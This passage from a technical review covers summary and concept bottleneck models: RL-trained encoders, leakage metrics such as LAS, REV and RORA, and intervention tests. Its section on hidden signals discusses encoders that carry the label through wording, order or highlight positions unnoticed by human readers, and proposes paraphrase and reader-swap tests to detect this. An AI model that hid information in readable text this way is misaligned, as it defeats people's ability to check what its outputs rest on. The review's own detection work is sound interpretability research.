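| 9 − 4 | right | wrong (weak at subtraction) |
| 3 × 7 | right | wrong (trouble with 7) |
| 6 + 2 | wrong (involves a 6) | right (excels at addition) |

The summary also omits the pupil's problem with carrying. A teacher who relied on it would drill subtraction in general, although the pupil can subtract correctly when the result isn't negative and no 6 is involved.

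A teacher who sees that the summary is wrong or incomplete can edit it before it goes to the decoder, whereas a conventional model has no obvious place to add such information. To test this kind of edit, the researchers removed all questions about one operation from the encoder's input and then added a sentence about the pupil's mastery of that operation to the summary. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%.

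### Training the encoder on the decoder's accuracy

Nobody has a collection of ideal summaries to train on, so the encoder learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out summaries and becomes more likely to write the kind that earn a high reward. The general form of the reward is

$$R(S; g) = \phi\big(\mathrm{Acc}(\tilde X, X),\ \mathrm{Acc}(\tilde Y, Y),\ |S|,\ \Omega(S)\big).$$

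The two accuracies measure how well the decoder, reading only $S$, predicts past answers $X$ and new answers $Y$. The length $|S|$ can be used to penalize long summaries, and $\Omega(S)$ can reward a required structure, such as a section on misconceptions. The function $\phi$ sets how much each term counts.

The main experiment used only one of these terms, accuracy on 20 new questions, with a fixed limit of 128 tokens for the summary. The encoder was Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, and the decoder was a larger version of Gemma that didn't change during training. The encoder wrote five summaries for each pupil. Suppose that with these summaries the decoder gets 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 of the 20 questions right. The rewards then range from 0.70 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best summary gets a score of (0.90 − 0.80)/0.07, or about 1.4, and training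 makes the encoder more likely to write it. The worst gets about −1.4 and becomes less likely. This technique is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

Training on 800 pupils raised accuracy on 200 others. Accuracy rose from 92% to 99% for pupils with no misconceptions and from 74% to 82% for those with three or more, five points above GPT-4o on the same group. The summaries also became more specific and more accurate about which operations each pupil had mastered, according to GPT-5, which compared them with the true states.

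However, neither the share of real misconceptions that appeared in the summaries nor the number of invented ones changed significantly. The paper's example is more encouraging than this average. It concerns a pupil who fails every multiplication involving a 9, a problem that was missing from an early summary but included in the final one.

A rough calculation suggests that the reward does so little for misconceptions because they affect few questions. A quarter of the questions multiply two numbers between 1 and 10, and about 19% of those involve a 7, so if a pupil's only problem is multiplying by 7, it affects about one question in 20. Identifying the problem in the summary would therefore increase the reward by about 0.05 on average. It would add nothing in more than a third of random sets of 20 questions, because they contain no multiplication by 7. Describing subtraction correctly affects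 five questions in 20, so the encoder gets much more reward for learning to do that.

This matters because misconceptions are the main thing a summary can express that a list of skill scores can't. Rewarding accuracy favours information that affects many predictions, but a teacher may care most about a narrow error that is easy to fix. One remedy would be to choose the 20 questions to test for likely misconceptions more often than ordinary practice does.

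Berthon and van der Schaar tried a different remedy in a separate experiment, setting $\Omega(S)$ to 1 if the summary contained the word "misconception" and 0 otherwise. The share of summaries with the word rose from under 80% to over 95% after a few training steps. This shows that a reward can shape a summary's content, but "no clear misconceptions" would earn the same reward as a correct diagnosis.

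### How much the bottleneck loses

To measure what the summary leaves out, Berthon and van der Schaar compared each model's predictions from a summary with its predictions directly from the pupil's answers. They used the simulated pupils and real ones from Eedi, an online maths platform. Each cell of the table gives the figure for direct prediction first, then the figure for prediction through a summary, without any training. AUC measures how well a model ranks the questions a pupil will get right above the others.

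| Model | Simulated, accuracy | Simulated, AUC | Real, accuracy | Real, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 → 0.87 | – | 0.71 → 0.68 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 → 0.80 | – | 0.66 → 0.66 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.64 |

With GPT-5, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the simulated pupils but reduced it by three points on the real ones. With Gemma, it seems to have raised accuracy on the simulated pupils by 16 points. A summary can't contain more information about the pupil than the answers it came from, so the summary must have helped Gemma use the information in them.

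The AUC figures suggest that Gemma 3 12B's apparent gain came from a better threshold between "right" and "wrong". Predicting directly, Gemma ranked the questions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96, but its threshold was badly placed. With a summary, the threshold was better but the ranking was worse. Adjusting the threshold for direct prediction would be easy and would probably remove the apparent gain. The drop in AUC is a better measure of what the summary lost, and it is substantial in both datasets. The GPT models don't have AUC figures because their developer doesn't release the necessary probabilities, so the tie at 0.87 could hide a similar loss.

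About 68% of the answers from real pupils in the Eedi data are correct, so predicting "right" every time would score about as well as GPT-5 did with its summaries. The comparison is partly unfair because GPT-5 had no training data from which to learn how often pupils succeed. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to predict from GPT-5's summaries, it reached an accuracy of 0.70 and an AUC of 0.73. The best AUC from a conventional model was 0.67, so the summaries contain useful information about real pupils. But Gemma 3 27B reached 0.76 directly from the answers without any training.

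Longer summaries narrowed the gap to direct prediction. In one example, GPT-4o summarised 30 answers from a real pupil and then predicted four more. Two of the four predictions were wrong when the summary was limited to 128 tokens, but all four were right with a limit of 256 or 512. The 512-token summary is mostly lists of topics the pupil got right or wrong, including ten numbered weaknesses. With enough space, an encoder can copy the data instead of summarising it, and the bottleneck then restricts very little.

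Copying can happen in a short summary too. For a simulated pupil who forgets to carry, GPT-5 listed four additions the pupil had missed: 3+8, 8+12, 6+15 and 15+8. All four require carrying, but the summary never mentions carrying. The decoder may work out the rule from the list, and so may an attentive teacher, but then the teacher is doing the diagnosis. The judge, which was also GPT-5 but wasn't told which model had written each summary, gave this one full marks overall.

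### One model in both roles

Berthon and van der Schaar trained the encoder and kept the decoder fixed. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one model as both encoder and decoder and trained it on both tasks at once. The input is two weeks of measurements from phones and wearable devices, such as hours of sleep, time at home and how often the person unlocked the phone. The model, Qwen3-4B, first describes the two weeks in words. Any reasoning it wrote before the description is removed, so that the reasoning can't pass on extra information. The model then reads only the description and predicts the person's anxiety or depression score on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 6.

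For a prediction that misses the true score by $d$ points, Fan and colleagues set the reward at

$$e^{-d^2/2.88}.$$

A correct prediction receives a reward of 1, a prediction one point off receives 0.71, and a prediction two points off receives 0.25. An answer in the wrong format receives 0. The model makes eight attempts at each case, and GRPO reinforces the descriptions and predictions with above-average rewards. A penalty keeps the model's language close to that of the original model, which should make it less likely to develop a private code between its two stages.

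The next table gives the average error in points on people from groups that were not in the training data:

| Method | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 2.19 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, through a summary | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct, trained | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, through a summary, trained (TimeSRL) | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5, direct | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5, through a summary | 1.66 | 1.92 |
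| Best model without a language model | 1.28 | 1.26 |

Without training, the summary made predictions worse for both language models. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a person whose true anxiety score was 1 had slept only 2.3 hours on the ninth night. In its summary, the untrained Qwen model focused mostly on poor sleep and isolation and concluded that the pattern was consistent with anxiety. It then predicted a 6. GPT-5 also focused on the worrying signs and predicted a 4. The trained model went through sleep, movement and phone use separately, described the ninth day as an outlier in an otherwise fairly stable period, and predicted a 1.

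The untrained model's summary already stated the diagnosis, so the second stage had little to do except assign it a number. This is the same problem as a concept that restates the label, and it is especially harmful here because the diagnosis was wrong. The trained model's summary instead gave the second stage evidence on which to base a prediction. It was also about three times as long, at roughly 1,500 words, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving less out. Fan and colleagues think the organisation of the summary matters more than its length, but acknowledge that a few examples can't establish this.

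Most of the gain in the table comes from training, which cut the error of direct prediction from 2.19 to 1.34 for anxiety. Adding the summary reduced it by another 0.10, which is small, but it is surprising that a bottleneck improved accuracy at all. Fan and colleagues argue that a description like "sleep became irregular" means much the same in any group of people, whereas raw numbers vary with the device, the place and the year. A model that predicts from descriptions should therefore work better on new groups.

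To test this, they trained the model on one study and applied it to another that used different devices. Its error for anxiety was 1.29, close to the 1.24 of a model trained and tested on the same study. For depression the gap was wider, with an error of 1.43 compared with 1.22. A strong conventional method had errors of 1.54 for anxiety and 3.19 for depression, but it could use only the measurements that both studies had in common. They did not compare the model with a language model trained to predict directly, without a summary, so the good transfer could be due to the language model's general knowledge rather than the bottleneck.

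It would also help to train a version whose second stage sees both the summary and the measurements. If that version did as well as TimeSRL, the gain in accuracy would come from writing the summary first, not from hiding the measurements. Hiding them would still be worthwhile for the explanation, because it ensures that the prediction comes from the summary. Even then, as Fan and colleagues point out, a readable summary isn't necessarily faithful.

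### Turning the text back into numbers

A summary can also be an intermediate step towards concept scores. In LangCBM, from *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, a vision-language model writes descriptions of visual concepts. A small additional system then extracts the concepts from the descriptions and predicts the label. Training uses labelled examples, optionally followed by reinforcement learning. The paper reports concept and label accuracy competitive with other concept bottlenecks.

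For the restaurant review, this would mean converting "liked the pasta, long wait, cold room" to +1 for food, −1 for service and −1 for atmosphere. People could again compare scores across reviews and correct them one at a time. But the list of concepts would also be fixed again, so a complaint about the bill would not affect the prediction unless one of the concepts covered it. The complaint would still be in the text, where it could help someone decide which concept to add next.

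In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) use GPT-5.5 to describe the mental state of a social media post's writer in one or two sentences. An embedding model converts the description into 768 numbers without individual labels, and a standard classifier predicts from those numbers. Kim and colleagues suggest that clinicians could read the description to understand what information the classifier used.

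The description is a real bottleneck because the 768 numbers depend only on it, but reading it doesn't show which part affected the prediction. A linear classifier's weights are the same for every post, as in the restaurant model, but they apply to unnamed numbers, and nobody can interpret a weight of 0.8 on the 412th. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, often failed Cao's tests of negation, so the classifier may have trouble distinguishing "shows signs of depression" from "shows no signs of depression". Deleting phrases from the description and repeating the prediction, as Cagliyan and colleagues do with captions, would give a better idea of which phrases affected the result.

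The summaries improved accuracy only in some cases. These are the results for deciding whether a post shows depression:

| Classifier | Embedding of the post | Embedding of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| Support vector machine | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Random forest | 85.4% | 87.8% |

Kim and colleagues write that the summaries did better than features taken directly from the posts, which holds for two of the three classifiers in the table. But all three classifiers did better with the embedding of the post plus counts of certain kinds of words, such as emotional words and pronouns, than with the summary. GPT-5.5 did better still, at around 97%, when it read the post and answered directly. Much of what GPT-5.5 could tell from a post was therefore lost somewhere between its summary and the classifier's prediction.

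All of these figures may overstate how well the models would perform in real use, because every post in the "not depressed" group came from two Reddit forums, one about moral disputes and one about embarrassing mistakes. A model could score well by recognising those forums, without learning much about depression.

Summaries were more useful for rating the severity of depression on a four-level scale. Logistic regression on summary embeddings was the most accurate method at 58%, slightly ahead of the other trained classifiers and well ahead of asking GPT-5.5 directly. The boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and "severe" depend on how the people who labelled the data used those words. A classifier can learn this usage from labelled examples, which GPT-5.5 did not have.

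## How a readable summary can hide what the prediction rests on

A decoder that sees only a summary must base its prediction on that text or on what it learned in training. Anyone can read the summary, but it is much harder to find out whether the decoder uses the words the way a person would. Its use of the words can differ from a person's in more ways with a summary than with a short list of concepts.

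Ten concepts with three possible values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so they can carry at most log₂ 59,049, or about 15.8 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry almost as much as all ten concepts, log₂ 50,000 or about 15.6 bits. A summary of 128 tokens, the limit in Berthon and van der Schaar's main experiment, could therefore carry about 2,000 bits, far more than the 2.3 bits needed for a rating from one to five stars.

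Readable English uses only part of that capacity, because the next word is often easy to guess. At a perplexity of 13, the figure for CB-LLM's Yelp texts, a token carries log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits on average, or about 470 bits for 128 tokens. That is still 200 times the number needed to encode the rating. The spare capacity lets a summary mention the late friend or the ice hotel, but also carry the rating itself, sometimes in a form that readers don't notice.

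### A verdict with reasons attached

Suppose the encoder summarises the restaurant review as "A one-star experience: long wait, cold room, though the pasta was good." The decoder can predict one star from the first few words and ignore the reasons that follow. Those reasons may be true, but changing them would not have changed the prediction.

One test is to delete the verdict from the summary and run the decoder again. If the prediction rises from one star to three, the wait and the cold room didn't support the one-star prediction.

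Finding the verdict in the text is the difficult part. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) uses a word list to flag explanations of a patient's predicted risk of death that contain terms such as "survived" or "expired", and excludes them from the quality scores. A word list takes little compute, but it would miss an indirect verdict such as "we'll be warning our friends". *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a language model to find where a piece of reasoning first states the full answer, even in paraphrase. This catches more verdicts, but it still doesn't count broad hints.

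*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) uses a simple program to show how serious the problem can be. The program searches for a label's name in the first 1,500 characters of a court document. Without using a model, it reached 96% accuracy on one Dutch task, where always giving the most common label scores 50%. On a Polish task it reached 66%, and seven language models beat it by only one to seven points. Removing the headers from 1,000 Lithuanian documents reduced the number that named their label from 1,000 to 58. However, some leaks are in the running text, and removing them requires rewriting the document.

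Summaries can also mix reasons with verdicts. "Dreadful service" contains both, as does "so annoyed by the wait that they left". An editor could remove the verdict from the first by changing it to "slow service", but that might also remove a real difference between a bad evening and a mildly disappointing one.

### Measuring how much of an explanation is the label

Researchers met this problem earlier, in explanations that a model writes alongside its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much an explanation helps a simulator, meaning a person or second model that tries to predict the first model's output. They separated the explanations that give the output away from the ones that don't. For input $x_i$, output $\hat y_i$ and explanation $\hat e_i$, let $k_i$ be 1 if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, and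 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the simulator predicts correctly from the information in the brackets, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in the group.

If 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5, the plain average gain is 25 points. LAS weights the two groups equally, which gives 17.5 points.

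Adjusting for leakage changes which explanations look good. On commonsense questions, explanations from one model let the simulator predict 92.3% of outputs, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, while the human ones had an LAS of 14.7. Crowd workers' ratings were a poor guide here, because the best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away, although the effect was small (on one dataset, 3.21 against 3.02 on a five-point scale).

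Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% of the time when the task is judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This matters for summary bottlenecks, where the label has to be predictable from the summary. If the decoder serves as its own simulator, it predicts its output from the summary every time. Then $k_i$ is always 1, the group with $k_i = 0$ is empty, and LAS is undefined, so it can't be applied as it stands. A low rate of "leakage" in the LAS sense would only mean that the decoder was poor at predicting the label from the summary.

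Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to measure only what an explanation adds. They compare it with a vacuous explanation $b$, which turns the question and its answer into a statement, for example "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two models learn to predict the label $y$, one ($g'$) from $b$ alone and the other ($g$) from $b$ together with the real explanation $r$. The score is

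$$\mathrm{REV}(x,y,r) = -\log g'[b](y) + \log g[r,b](y).$$

If the label's probability is 0.6 with $b$ and 0.9 with $r$ added, REV is about 0.41. A score of zero means $r$ adds nothing, and a negative score means $r$ lowers the label's probability. An explanation of a wrong answer can also score well, because REV measures support for the given label, correct or not.

Because $b$ contains the answer, a model that learns to extract it will already give that answer a probability near 1, so even an excellent explanation can add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues paraphrased some of the vacuous statements to stop the models from learning a template, but the statements still contained the answer.

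Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, make this objection and propose a measure that tries to remove the leak before scoring. If $R_L$ is the part of the explanation that gives the label away, they want the information in the rest:

$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X).$$

The $\mathcal V$ means that only information that a chosen family of models can use counts. The procedure has three steps:

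1. **Find the leak.** A very small model predicts the label from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
2. **Rewrite it.** A language model replaces those words with ones that suit each possible label, which produces versions that say "true" and versions that say "false".
3. **Train a reader that ignores it.** The evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

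The final score is the average of $\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, where $\Phi$ is that reader and $\Theta$ is a model trained without any explanation.

Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Only the order within each column matters, because the scales differ:

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
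|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" and nothing else | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

REV gives its best score to the explanation that only states the answer. RORA scores both sets of facts much better than that explanation, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score.

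RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did. The version without leak correction produced the same ranking, so this agreement is weaker evidence for RORA than the table is.

For a summary bottleneck, $x$ would drop out of both terms because the decoder never receives it. The terms would then compare the decoder's accuracy given a summary without its verdict to its accuracy given no summary. However, RORA's first step looks for words that reveal the label, so it would probably miss a label revealed by a summary's length or order.

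### Claims that the input doesn't support

Suppose the summary is "Good pasta, rude waiter, cold room," but the reviewer complained about an hour's wait and didn't describe the waiter. If the decoder predicts two stars because of the rudeness, the summary correctly shows what the decoder used, even though it is wrong about the restaurant.

To test whether a text supports its summary, someone has to look for a passage that supports each claim. A separate language model can do the first pass, and its work is easier to check if it quotes the passages it finds. The test has to accept claims that the text supports without stating, because useful summaries draw conclusions. For example, four wrong additions that all require carrying would support "forgets to carry", even if that phrase never appears in the pupil's answers.

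In Berthon and van der Schaar's tests on simulated pupils, the Gemma models identified more of the pupils' actual misconceptions than GPT-4o did, but also reported more misconceptions the pupils didn't have. GPT-5 identified the most actual misconceptions and reported the fewest false ones. There is no record of what a real pupil actually understands, so a teacher would have to check the summary against the pupil's answers.

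Checking each claim in a summary against the review doesn't catch omissions. "Long wait, cold room" is accurate but leaves out the diner's praise for the pasta. It's also necessary to check whether each opinion in the review appears in the summary. Some omissions are harmless, so a person still has to judge which ones would have changed the overall impression.

### What the decoder already knew

A summary might read "Dinner at a world-famous restaurant in Paris; the guests ordered the tasting menu." It contains no opinion, but a decoder may well predict five stars from the restaurant's reputation. Someone who read the summary and saw the correct prediction would assume that the review was enthusiastic.

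A decoder can be fairly accurate without any summary because it can use general knowledge, such as that most restaurant reviews are positive or that most pupils get easy questions right. To measure this effect, researchers can give the decoder an empty summary or a summary of a different case. If a decoder correctly predicts 82% of a pupil's answers from the right summary, 72% from another pupil's and 70% from an empty one, the summary contributes about 12 points and general knowledge the rest.

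The empty test can mislead if the decoder was never trained on empty summaries. It may make odd predictions from them, which would make the real summaries look better than they are. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training a separate model for the baseline. Hase and colleagues use one model but randomly hide either the input or the explanation during training, so that it learns to predict when either one is missing.

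Swapping summaries is more informative when the two cases are similar. A weak pupil's summary will worsen predictions about a strong pupil even if the decoder uses only general ability. If the two pupils have the same share of right answers, a drop in accuracy after the swap shows that the decoder uses something more specific.

Neither test would detect the problem with the restaurant in Paris, because the restaurant's reputation affects the prediction only once the summary mentions the restaurant. Replacing the name and city with "a restaurant" would reveal the problem. The same kind of replacement would work for any other name that a language model is likely to associate with good or bad qualities.

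### A faithful text that people misread

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a method similar to the summary bottleneck, in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor sees only those words. The highlight is a faithful explanation by the usual definition, since nothing else reaches the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this isn't enough, because the predictor may use the highlight in a way that no reader would expect.

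One of their examples is a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" does. The selector can use "Iran" to classify the review as negative, then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which leads it to the same answer. The reader would think the model made an understandable mistake about a mildly critical phrase, when the mistake actually came from a prejudice about Iran.

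Everything in such an explanation is true, so checking its claims won't reveal what the prediction rests on, but changing the input might. If the selector stops highlighting "disappointed" when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", it selected the word to fit a prediction it had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call this hidden sequence "predict-select-predict".

They also consider what they call Trojan explanations, in which a highlight conveys information through its form rather than its words. To test whether this could happen, they trained a classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it predicted one system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlight, along with its length, predicted 58% of that system's decisions. The same counts from the full review predicted 51%.

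As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that any predictor used these signals. Some of the effect may have an innocent explanation, such as happy reviewers tending to put their opinion at the end. But the signals were present, and nothing in the design kept the predictor from using them.

They trace both problems to training the selector on the final task. People read a highlight either as a summary, chosen before anyone knew the answer, or as evidence for an answer, and a selector trained this way guarantees neither. To produce a real summary, the selector would need to have no access to the task, which, in 2020, they thought no system had achieved. For evidence, they suggest predicting from the full text first, then choosing a passage and verifying that the same predictor reaches the same answer from it. This method doesn't misrepresent the passage's role, but it gives up the bottleneck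 because the original prediction uses the full text.

### When training rewards whatever the decoder can use

In a summary bottleneck, the signal could be in the choice of words, the order of topics or the emphasis. For example, an encoder might tend to mention the food first when the diner was happy and last otherwise. "Good pasta, long wait, cold room" and "Long wait, cold room, good pasta" list the same facts. A careful reader might sense a difference in tone but would be unlikely to guess that it changed the predicted rating by a star.

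This can happen without intention or even training. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined test sets in which a model must tell true answers from false ones. Six surface features that ignore content separated the two with an AUC of 0.973 on a set about hallucinated answers and 0.821 on a medical set. Word count alone gave 0.710 on the medical set, so length was only part of the pattern.

Training the encoder on the decoder's accuracy may make this problem worse, because the reward rises whenever the decoder predicts better, whether or not a person could have drawn the same conclusion from the summary. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves an extreme case for selectors trained jointly with a predictor. If the input fully determines the class, the selector can convey the class by its choice of which single feature to pass on, and the predictor never needs that feature's value.

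Experiments on communication between models show a milder version. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that models that had learned natural language could quickly drift away from it when training rewarded only success at a task. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it. If both learn together, they can settle on uses of words that work for them but not for people. The paper calls one form of this "pragmatic drift" and measures it as the gap in performance between the model listener and human listeners.

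They expected less drift with a listener that doesn't change during training. Berthon and van der Schaar's main experiment had this safeguard because only the encoder was trained. An encoder can still adapt to a fixed decoder's peculiarities, but the two can't develop new conventions together. In Fan and colleagues' system, where one model is both encoder and decoder, the language penalty keeps the text fluent but doesn't ensure that it keeps its meaning. Lee and colleagues got the best results when they combined a constraint on fluency with one that tied the words to pictures.

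None of this is evidence that either system's summaries contain hidden information. The trained summaries in both papers read like ordinary descriptions, but they would read that way with or without hidden information, so reading more of them won't settle the question.

### Paraphrase the summary, or change the reader

A better test is to have a separate model restate each summary's facts in different words and a different order, then run the decoder on the new version. The rewriting model must not see the original input or the label. If the prediction rested on the facts, accuracy should hardly change.

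Paraphrasing loses some facts too, so the drop in accuracy should be compared with the drop for the same encoder before training. Suppose accuracy falls from 82% on the trained encoder's summaries to 70% on their paraphrases, but only from 75% to 72% for the untrained encoder. About three points of the 12-point drop are then the ordinary effect of paraphrasing. The other nine are evidence that training taught the encoder to use wording that a paraphrase destroys, though they could also come from finer details that the rewriting model tends to drop. Comparing the facts in a sample of summaries and their paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations.

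Without retraining on the paraphrases, the test shows what the current decoder depends on. Training a new decoder on them shows how much information about the label survives in any form. Both are worth knowing, and they can differ a lot when the decoder is a small classifier that was trained on only one style of text.

The other approach is to keep the summary and have a different model or a person make the prediction from it. If the summary contains a code that works between one encoder and one decoder, that code should be much less useful to another model and useless to a person.

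Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on reasoning. They gave two small models the first part of a strong model's working and measured how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 strong models, at 81%, but its reasoning was the second least useful to the small ones. Across all 12, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39. The pattern is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the more accurate models and had the most useful reasoning.

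An early statement of the answer could have inflated these scores, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84. The two small models also largely agreed on the ranking, which suggests that the choice of reader isn't critical. A low score is more likely to result from a strong model skipping steps that weaker ones need than from its using a code.

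Human readers matter most, but they differ from models for ordinary reasons. When three of the researchers behind leakage-adjusted simulatability did the simulator's task themselves, they were better than the model at predicting people's answers, while the model was better at predicting a model's answers. The average difference was 12.8 points, part of which may be because the model had trained for the task and the researchers hadn't. A gap of that size between a decoder and a human reader is therefore not concerning on its own. It would be concerning if the gap widened as the encoder trained because the decoder got better at predicting from the summaries and people didn't.

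### Free of leakage by construction?

Cagliyan and colleagues say that their Caption Bottleneck Models, which classify photographs from written captions, are free of leakage by construction. The design does prevent several kinds of leakage. The classifier reads only text, so it gets no information directly from the picture, and a neutral phrase replaces class names. The captioning model also doesn't change during training, so it can't learn to tailor its captions to the classifier.

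The frozen captioning model is the most valuable of these safeguards. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a summariser with no access to the task, and this model comes close, although its prompt reflects the type of images and how fine the distinctions between classes are.

A caption can still reveal the species after a neutral phrase replaces its name. A captioning model that recognises a bird can mention typical features of the species that aren't visible in the photograph, such as a red crest hidden behind a branch. A caption can also identify the species without naming it, as "the bird on the Canadian one-dollar coin" identifies a loon. The neutral phrase could itself be a clue if the captioning model names familiar species more readily than obscure ones, because the phrase would then appear more often in captions of familiar species.

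The classifier can also learn from the wording. Even without any reward, a captioning model may have habits, such as calling swans "elegant" and crows "sleek", and a classifier trained on thousands of its captions can learn them. The captions contain much more than enough text to carry such patterns, because the classifier reads up to 512 tokens of each caption and usually has five captions per image, while naming one of 200 bird species takes only 7.6 bits.

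To show that the explanations are faithful, Cagliyan and colleagues took images from the 20 classes the classifier got wrong most often and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. But the ranked phrases were those whose removal had lowered the classifier's score for that class, so adding them could be expected to raise it. The phrase "elegant" would pass this test if the classifier had learned to associate it with swans.

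They also had GPT-3.5 judge whether the phrases for each bird fit the species, and 92% did. That is a good result for a description of the species, but the check can't detect a crest that the captioning model added from its training data rather than from the photograph, because that crest would also fit the species. Detecting it requires comparing the caption with the photograph.

In their discussion of accuracy, Cagliyan and colleagues more fairly call the bottleneck "leakage-resistant". The captioning model is frozen, so it is very unlikely to produce what looks like a deliberate code. One could test how much the classifier relies on habits of wording by paraphrasing all the captions with a second model, training a new classifier on the paraphrases and counting how many birds it still identifies correctly.

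## Testing the explanation by changing concepts and by asking people

Changing a concept score, unlike just reading it, can show whether the prediction depends on it. Researchers have run this test on several bottleneck models for text. They have also asked people to judge the explanations, but these judgments mostly measure something other than whether the prediction depends on the scores.

### How to change a concept

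Hard scores are easy to change, since a −1 for service can simply become 0 or +1. Soft scores need a convention, usually Koh and colleagues' rule that the 95th percentile of the training scores stands for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that this has no basis in probability theory. By Bayes' rule, a present concept goes with a whole range of scores $z$,

$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(c)},$$

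and no single value can stand in for that range.

The percentile rule can also fail for rare concepts. If one review in 200 mentions food poisoning, even a perfect detector gives high scores to only 0.5% of reviews. The 95th-percentile score then comes from a review that doesn't mention food poisoning, so setting the concept to "present" gives the label predictor a value that means "absent". Using the typical score of the training texts that have the concept would avoid this.

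A person can intervene on a summary by editing the text and running the decoder again. This needs no percentiles, but the size of the change depends on the wording, since "slow service" and "dreadful service" may lower the rating by different amounts. The rest of the summary can also contradict the edit. If an editor adds that the staff were friendly but leaves in "walked out without tipping", nobody knows in advance how the conflict will affect the rating.

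### Accuracy as the corrections add up

The standard test replaces wrong concept scores with the true ones, a few concepts at a time, and plots accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. If accuracy rises, the prediction depends on the scores and uses them in roughly the right way. If it stays flat, the scores may already have been right, or the prediction may ignore them. If it falls, this suggests that the label predictor relied on something in the scores other than the concepts.

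The order of the corrections matters too. Almudévar and colleagues corrected concepts either in random order or starting with those the model was least sure of. In both cases, ordinary bottleneck models for images sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Their own model, which penalises extra information in the concept scores, improved more than the others when only some of the concepts were corrected. On a dataset of animal photographs, where little extra information leaked into any model's scores, corrections affected all the models almost equally.

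*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)* reports that C3M's training on blended examples made corrections to concept scores for restaurant and film reviews more effective and reduced the damage from wrong corrections. These two results are hard to explain together, because in a linear label predictor, changing the food score from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to the total whether the correction is right or wrong. Blending may have made the other scores more accurate, so that they more often outweighed a single mistake.

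De Santis and colleagues report that LICEM, whose weights depend on the text, responds better to interventions than earlier designs. In their drug review example, "side effects" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of −1.8, so it contributes −1.44, and setting the score to 0 removes exactly that contribution. The effect of adding a concept the model missed is less predictable. When a concept's score is near 0, its weight hardly affects the prediction, and LICEM's training penalises large weights, so the weight may also be near 0. Changing the score to 1 could then have very little effect. Researchers testing interventions on this kind of model should therefore report results for added and removed concepts separately.

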